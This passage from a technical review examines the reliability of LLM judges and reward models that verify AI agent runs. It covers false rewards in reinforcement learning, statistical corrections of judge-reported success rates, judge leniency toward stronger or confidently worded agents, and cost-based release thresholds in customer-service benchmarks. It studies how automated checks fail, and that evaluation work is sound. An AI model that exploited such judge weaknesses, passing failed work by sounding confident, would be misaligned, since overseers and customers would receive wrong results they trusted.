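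Two limitations weaken the null result. Both sets of models improved by only about two points over the starting model, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be over a third of the gain. The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty or used invalid input. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect checkers, one of which also supplied the final scores.

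Zhang's most useful result for developers may be a check before training that takes little compute. For each problem, Zhang took 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. The overall false positive rate would not have shown this difference. A developer could do the same for an agent by having people label a few accepted runs per task, though that costs far more than running tests.

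### Choosing the best of several attempts

All of these experiments used arithmetic, mathematics or short programs. An agent run can have dozens of steps, so one false reward reinforces many actions. Runs are also slower to collect, so there are fewer to average out random errors. *SWE-RM*, from December 2025, includes a training study of agentic verification, although Gupta and Joshi write that none exist yet. The agents in *SWE-RM* fix bugs in real software projects by reading files, editing code and running commands.

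The team compared two early reward models, A and B, that looked equally good at selection. When the agent made several attempts at each problem and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, the share of problems solved rose by 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B. When the models were used to provide rewards for training, however, the agent improved steadily with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

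Selection depends only on the order of the scores within each task. Suppose a judge gives these scores to three attempts at each of two tasks:

| Task | Success | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The judge picks the success on both tasks, so its selection is perfect. If the developer instead sets a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts all three attempts at task 1 and none at task 2. Its recall and false positive rate are both 50%, so its J is 0. All attempts at the same task earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing.

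Judges A and B differed in ways that selection didn't reveal. A's ROC AUC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Judge B gave low scores to some successful runs and high scores to some failures.

These differences support *SWE-RM*'s advice to check both AUC and calibration, but two judges aren't enough to show which property mattered, because A was better on both. AUC may also be partly the wrong measure, because *SWE-RM* calculates it over runs from all tasks together. It therefore falls when a judge scores every attempt at one task higher than every attempt at another, which is why perfect selection comes with an AUC of only 0.75 in the example above. If training uses the raw scores and subtracts the group mean, these differences between tasks cancel. An AUC calculated within each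 task and then averaged would be closer to what the agent learns from.

The paper's later experiments also show that selection results can hide large differences in calibration. *SWE-RM* varied the mix of successful and failed runs in the judge's training data. When one version of the judge picked among 32 attempts at each problem, 71.0% of problems were solved, and its calibration error was 0.12. Another version reached 71.8%, so a developer who looked only at selection would have preferred it, but its calibration error was 0.30.

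Using the final reward model to select among 32 attempts raised the share of problems Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved from 51.6% to 62.0%. In reinforcement learning, training with the reward model led to a score 3 points higher than training with unit tests.

More attempts don't always improve selection. Each extra attempt may succeed, but it may also be a failure that the judge scores very highly. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes selected worse attempts as the number of attempts grew. Selection with a yes-or-no judge also has a limit. If a developer picks at random from the accepted attempts at a task, the chance of picking a success approaches the judge's precision on that task as the number of attempts grows. That limit is 50% when the agent succeeds 10% of the time and the judge has 90% recall and 90% fail recall.

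### Whether false positives are worse than false negatives

Most people who train on verdicts worry more about false positives than false negatives. Lin and colleagues, for example, prioritize precision when filtering. The arithmetic experiments support the same priority for reinforcement learning, since systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning while systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapse. A false positive reinforces the behavior that led to a failure, whereas a false negative leaves a success unrewarded.

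Plesner and colleagues' experiments with real judges support the same conclusion. They replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision.

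False positives did not necessarily cause the difference. The team measured each judge on programs written by the model that judge had trained. Precision falls when correct programs are rarer, so poor training could have partly caused the low precision. There was also only one training run per judge.

The same study tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but that experiment can't settle the question either. A false negative event turned every result in a group into a failure, and a false positive event turned every result into a pass. Either event removes all differences within the group, so swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of training signals essentially unchanged.

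False negatives can also harm training. When OLMo was trained on arithmetic with random errors in the verdicts, it scored 80.0% if half of the right answers were rejected and 87.4% if half of the wrong ones were accepted. Gupta and Joshi also describe a mathematics study in which a small model rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Correcting these false negatives raised the average score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

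For random errors, much of the disagreement may come from the success rate. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' Python experiments, with J fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for training without errors. False positives should weaken the normalized signal more at low success rates like these, while false negatives should weaken it more at high rates like OLMo's, which rose above 80%. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that any constant false negative rate slows the last stage of learning, because the remaining failures then shrink in proportion to $1/t$ over training time $t$. They shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$ when the checker never rejects a success.

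The fit isn't perfect. Qwen also reached over 80% on the arithmetic task, but false positives lowered its score by about two points more than false negatives did. The published table gives only one score per setting, so chance could explain a difference that small.

The effect of a systematic error depends mainly on whether the agent can change its behavior to trigger or avoid it. The agent can usually avoid a false negative caused by the format of its answer, but not one caused by the task itself, as when *CUARewardBench* included a compressed image and no screenshot showed its file size. If a judge rejects every attempt at such a task, the agent learns nothing from the task, even when all its attempts succeed.

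A developer choosing between two judges for reinforcement learning should therefore first check whether either one reliably accepts a kind of failure that the agent could learn to produce. If neither does, J or MCC on the agent's own tasks is a better guide than precision alone. To test this directly on agents, researchers could train the same agent on easy and hard tasks with several judges that have the same J but different mixes of errors, and measure each judge's recall and false positive rate on new runs as training proceeds.

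## Using verdicts to estimate success rates and to release work

The share of an agent's runs that a judge accepts is only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate, because it includes the judge's errors, and collecting more runs doesn't remove them.

### The success rate a judge reports

With $b$ for the agent's true success rate, $R$ for the judge's recall and $f$ for its false positive rate, the judge accepts on average a share

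$$q = bR + (1-b)f$$

of all runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time and the judge has 90% recall and 90% fail recall. Accepted successes make up 9% of all runs and accepted failures another 9%, so the judge reports a success rate of 18%.

| True success rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by this judge | 10% | 18% | 26% | 50% | 82% | 90% |

With this judge, an agent that never succeeds scores 10%, and one that always succeeds scores 90%. The reported rate is correct when false acceptances and false rejections are equally numerous, which happens at a true success rate of $b = f/(f + 1 - R)$, or 50% for this judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with 90% recall and 70% fail recall, for which the two errors balance at 75%. That judge overstates the success rate of every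 agent whose true rate is below 75%, which includes most agents on difficult tasks.

### Correcting the reported rate

If recall and the false positive rate are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$b = \frac{q - f}{R - f} = \frac{q-f}{J}$$

In the example, (18% − 10%)/0.8 recovers the true rate of 10%. Statisticians call this the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns judges of agents that handle customers' transactions, argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, not just report the two side by side.

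In practice, the developer has to estimate $R$ and $f$ from a *calibration set*, a collection of runs that have both a verdict and a gold label. Suppose it contains $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures, and the judge then reads $n$ new runs. With $S$ for fail recall, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-b)^2\,\dfrac{S(1-S)}{m_0} + b^2\,\dfrac{R(1-R)}{m_1}}{J^2}$$

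Verdicts are easy to collect, so $n$ can be large enough to make the first term nearly zero. The other two terms depend on the number of human labels. Because the terms are divided by $J^2$, halving Youden's J at least doubles the width of the interval.

Suppose the judge reads 10,000 runs by the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, and people label another 200 chosen at random, of which 20 succeeded and 180 failed. If the judge's recall and fail recall are both 90%, the corrected estimate is 10% ± 5.3 points. If both are 60%, J is 0.2 and the margin is ± 34 points, which is too wide to be useful.

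Even the better judge's margin is disappointing, because the 200 human labels alone give 10% ± 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected verdicts give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If recall and fail recall are equal and verdicts are unlimited, both have to be at least about 85%. At 90%, the corrected verdicts are more precise only for agents that succeed between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to improve on the human labels on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

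The correction still fixes the bias. In simulations with 90% recall, 70% fail recall, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except near the crossing point. Lee and colleagues also recommend labelling more runs of the class that contributes more uncertainty. In the 18% example, their rule calls for about 4.6 labelled failures for each labelled success.

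### Combining verdicts with a few human labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the 200 labels only to measure the judge. It ignores the fact that 10% of those runs succeeded, which is itself an estimate of the agent's success rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from that estimate and uses the verdicts to adjust it:

$$\hat b = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{all}} - \hat q_{\text{labelled}})$$

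Here $\bar y$ is the success rate among the labelled runs, $\hat q_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of them that the judge accepts, $\hat q_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the large unlabelled set that it accepts, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose 12% of the labelled runs succeeded, and the judge accepts 20% of the labelled runs but only 18% of the unlabelled ones, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many successes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 12% + 0.5 × (18% − 20%) = 11%.

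If both sets of runs come from the same population, the two acceptance shares are equal on average, so the adjustment averages zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. The original PPI sets $\lambda$ to 1. The later PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

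The table compares the methods for the 10% agent, using human labels on 200 random runs and verdicts on 10,000 more. The margins are for approximate 95% intervals. The human labels alone give a margin of ±4.2 points.

| Recall and fail recall | Youden's J | Reported rate | Rogan-Gladen margin | PPI++ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 18% | ±5.3 points | ±3.3 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 26% | ±9.3 points | ±3.8 points |
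| 70% | 0.4 | 34% | ±16 points | ±4.0 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 42% | ±34 points | ±4.1 points |

PPI++ is never much worse than using the human labels alone, but it is noticeably better only with the best judge in the table. Plain PPI would give ±4.3 points with that judge, slightly worse than ignoring the judge.

The gain depends on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between verdicts and labels. When verdicts are plentiful, $m$ labels combined with verdicts give an estimate about as precise as $m/(1-\text{MCC}^2)$ labels would without a judge. For the 90% judge at a 10% success rate, MCC is 0.62, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 320. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluations that include agent runs, uses this ratio of effective to actual labels as its main measure of savings.

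PPI needs labelled runs that resemble the unlabelled ones, including in how often they succeed. If a developer takes the labels from a benchmark where half the runs succeeded, the 90% judge accepts exactly half of those runs, so plain PPI makes no correction and estimates 18% for the 10% agent. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 10%, because recall and the false positive rate are unchanged. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of PPI also assume that the choice of runs to label doesn't depend on the labels already seen. A developer who uses earlier labels to decide which runs look suspicious, and labels those next, needs a version designed for that.

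The Rogan-Gladen correction lets a developer label one set of runs and reuse it for every new agent, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every agent's runs.

### Equal agents with different scores

Suppose two agents both succeed 10% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of each agent's successes. It accepts 10% of the first agent's failures but 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second agent describes its work more confidently. The success rates estimated from the judge's verdicts are then 9% + 9% = 18% for the first agent and 9% + 18% = 27% for the second.

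Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates makes the comparison worse. The first agent's corrected score equals its true success rate, 10%, but the second's is (27% − 10%)/0.8 = 21%. The false gap grows from 9 points to 11 because the correction divides it by J.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more severe case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

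| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, and its interval excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. But similar values of J aren't enough to make it safe to share a correction. If a judge has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate on one agent, and 90% and 20% on another, J is 0.7 for both. Yet if both agents succeed on 10% of runs, the judge would pass 17% of runs for the first and 27% for the second.

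Lù and colleagues' AgentRewardBench data suggest that judges treat real agents unequally too. The table gives success rates on the 1,106 test runs according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree, and the rule-based verifiers.

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based verifiers | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% | +5.0 points |
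| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% | +4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% | +9.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% | +0.5 points |

The judge ranks the four agents in the same order as the experts, and its errors are smaller than the scripts' for three of them. But it puts GPT-4o only 3.6 points ahead of Qwen, compared with 9.0 points according to the experts. On the WebArena tasks it reverses their order, accepting 50.0% of GPT-4o's runs and 52.6% of Qwen's. With about 78 runs per agent, that is two more acceptances for Qwen, whereas the experts found seven more successes for GPT-4o.

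Lù and colleagues don't give the judge's false positive rate for each agent, but the success rates limit what it can be. If recall was the pooled 83% for every agent, the judge accepted about 17% of Qwen's failures and 4% of Llama's. It must have accepted at least 12% of Qwen's failures, even if it accepted all of Qwen's successes. It could have accepted that large a share of Llama's failures only if it missed more than half of Llama's successes. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because Llama can't read images and skipped the visual ones. On WebArena, where the agents attempted almost the same tasks, the judge still overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points and Llama's by 5.

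*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalyses these runs to separate the effect of the agent from that of the task. When agents failed the same tasks, judges were more likely to accept the failures of the stronger agents. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this extra leniency was positive for all 15 evaluators and averaged 0.80. This evidence is weaker than the number of evaluators makes it seem, because there were only four agents and every evaluator read the same runs. Judges are probably more lenient because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. If so, a fixed judge will overstate progress as an agent improves, and error rates measured on an older, weaker agent will understate how often the judge accepts a newer agent's failures.

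The false positive rate also depended on the task. The language-model judges accepted 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent solved. A weak agent fails more of the solvable tasks, which raises its overall false positive rate. This could explain why the judge was so lenient with Qwen, although Qwen was only the third-best agent.

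A developer who doesn't know the judge's error rates on a new agent can report a range for the success rate instead of a single number. Suppose the judge accepts 27% of the new agent's runs, its recall is 90%, and its false positive rate on past agents was between 10% and 20%. The true success rate could then be between 10% and 21%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting such a range, and having humans check a random sample of the new agent's runs, whenever the calibration set doesn't cover that agent. The paper's full procedure still needs to be tested on real agents with live judges.

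### Accepting customer-service work

An estimated success rate averages over many runs, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can partly cancel. But when a company uses verdicts to release work, each wrong acceptance reaches a customer. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) studied a judge that decides whether to release work in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Its Retail tasks include changing orders and handling returns, and its Airline tasks include changing bookings.

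After each run, the agent's own model read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether the task was complete. It had no access to the shop's or airline's database. The gold labels came from the benchmark's automatic check.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs: accepted / rejected | 76 / 16 | 10 / 7 |
| Wrong runs: accepted / rejected | 54 / 83 | 16 / 25 |
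| Base rate | 40% | 29% |
| Recall | 83% | 59% |
| Fail recall | 61% | 61% |
| Precision | 58% | 38% |
| NPV | 84% | 78% |

The judge caught the same share of wrong runs in both domains, but its precision was 20 points lower in Airline. By Bayes' rule, if the Retail judge kept its recall and fail recall but only 29% of runs were correct, its precision would be about 46%. The lower base rate therefore explains 12 of the 20 points. The other 8 come from lower recall, because the judge rejected 7 of the 17 correct Airline runs. With so few correct runs, the 95% interval for Airline recall is 36% to 78%. The Airline runs also cover only six tasks.

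These counts also show that error rates can transfer badly from one domain to another. The judge accepted 45% of the Airline runs, although only 29% were correct. Correcting the 45% with the Retail error rates gives a success rate of 12%, which is slightly further from the true 29% than the uncorrected 45% was.

Zhang and colleagues report a "false-pass" rate of 21% for Retail, which is a share of all runs and is easy to confuse with the share of accepted runs that were wrong. The judge failed to reject 54 wrong runs, but 6 of these hadn't ended normally, so no one would have taken them for completed tasks. The other 48 are false passes, and they make up 21% of all 229 runs. If all 76 correct runs that the judge didn't reject had ended normally, a customer would receive 124 results, of which 39% would be wrong.

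In a second Retail setup, which added planning, memory and repair to the agent, the judge rejected 38 of the 64 wrong runs that ended normally (59%), compared with 83 of 131 (63%) in the first setup. Its rejection rate across all wrong runs fell further, from 61% to 42% (38 of 91). The published false-pass rate implies that the other 27 runs never ended normally, so the judge had no chance to reject them.

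Other evidence suggests that agents' conversations are a poor basis for these decisions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judge models, with various prompts, could tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. No combination had a ROC AUC above 0.65, even when the judge received the full correct specification of the task. The Retail judge did somewhat better. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, which for a yes-or-no verdict equals a ROC AUC of 0.72. However, some of the failed runs it judged may have been easy to spot. In ten matched pairs of runs with Claude Haiku as the agent, the false-pass rate fell from 100% without the judge to zero with it.

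### Letting costs set the threshold

Whether 58% precision is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $L$ be the cost of accepting a wrong run and $c$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. If a run has probability $p$ of being correct, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average and rejecting it costs $pc$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+c}$$

If a wrong acceptance costs $30 and a wrong rejection costs $10, the company should accept only runs that are at least 75% likely to be correct. If the judge's scores are calibrated at the success rate of the runs it will see, the company can use 0.75 as the threshold. Otherwise, it can label some runs and choose the threshold with the lowest average cost, $(1-b)fL + b(1-R)c$. When successes become rarer, wrong acceptances (the first term) matter more, so the best threshold becomes stricter.

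With a yes-or-no verdict, the probability that a run is correct takes only two values, precision if the judge accepts the run and 1 − NPV if the judge rejects it. Following the judge is worthwhile only if $L/(L+c)$ lies between these values, which are 16% and 58% in Retail and 22% and 38% in Airline.

Suppose each type of error costs $10, so the required probability is 50%. The table gives the total cost of errors for the runs in the study. It excludes the cost of handling wrong runs that the company correctly withholds.

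| Policy | Retail, 229 runs | Airline, 58 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Release every run | $1,370 | $410 |
| Follow the judge | $700 | $230 |
| Withhold every run for a person to check | $920 | $170 |

The company should use the judge in Retail and ignore it in Airline, although the costs and the fail recall are the same in both domains. If a wrong acceptance cost $30, the company should withhold every run in both.

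Zhang and colleagues also estimate how much money the judge saves. They value each avoided false pass at $2 or $200 and subtract the cost of running the judge, which is less than one cent per run. The judge saves money in both cases, but they acknowledge that the calculation omits the cost of withholding correct work. In the Retail counts, avoiding 83 false passes at $2 each saves $166. Withholding 16 correct runs would cancel this saving if each cost more than about $10, and one of the study's scenarios values a successful run at $20. At $200 per false pass, using the judge costs far less than releasing every run, but withholding every run may cost even less. The judge also reads a run only after the agent has acted, so rejecting the run doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already issued.
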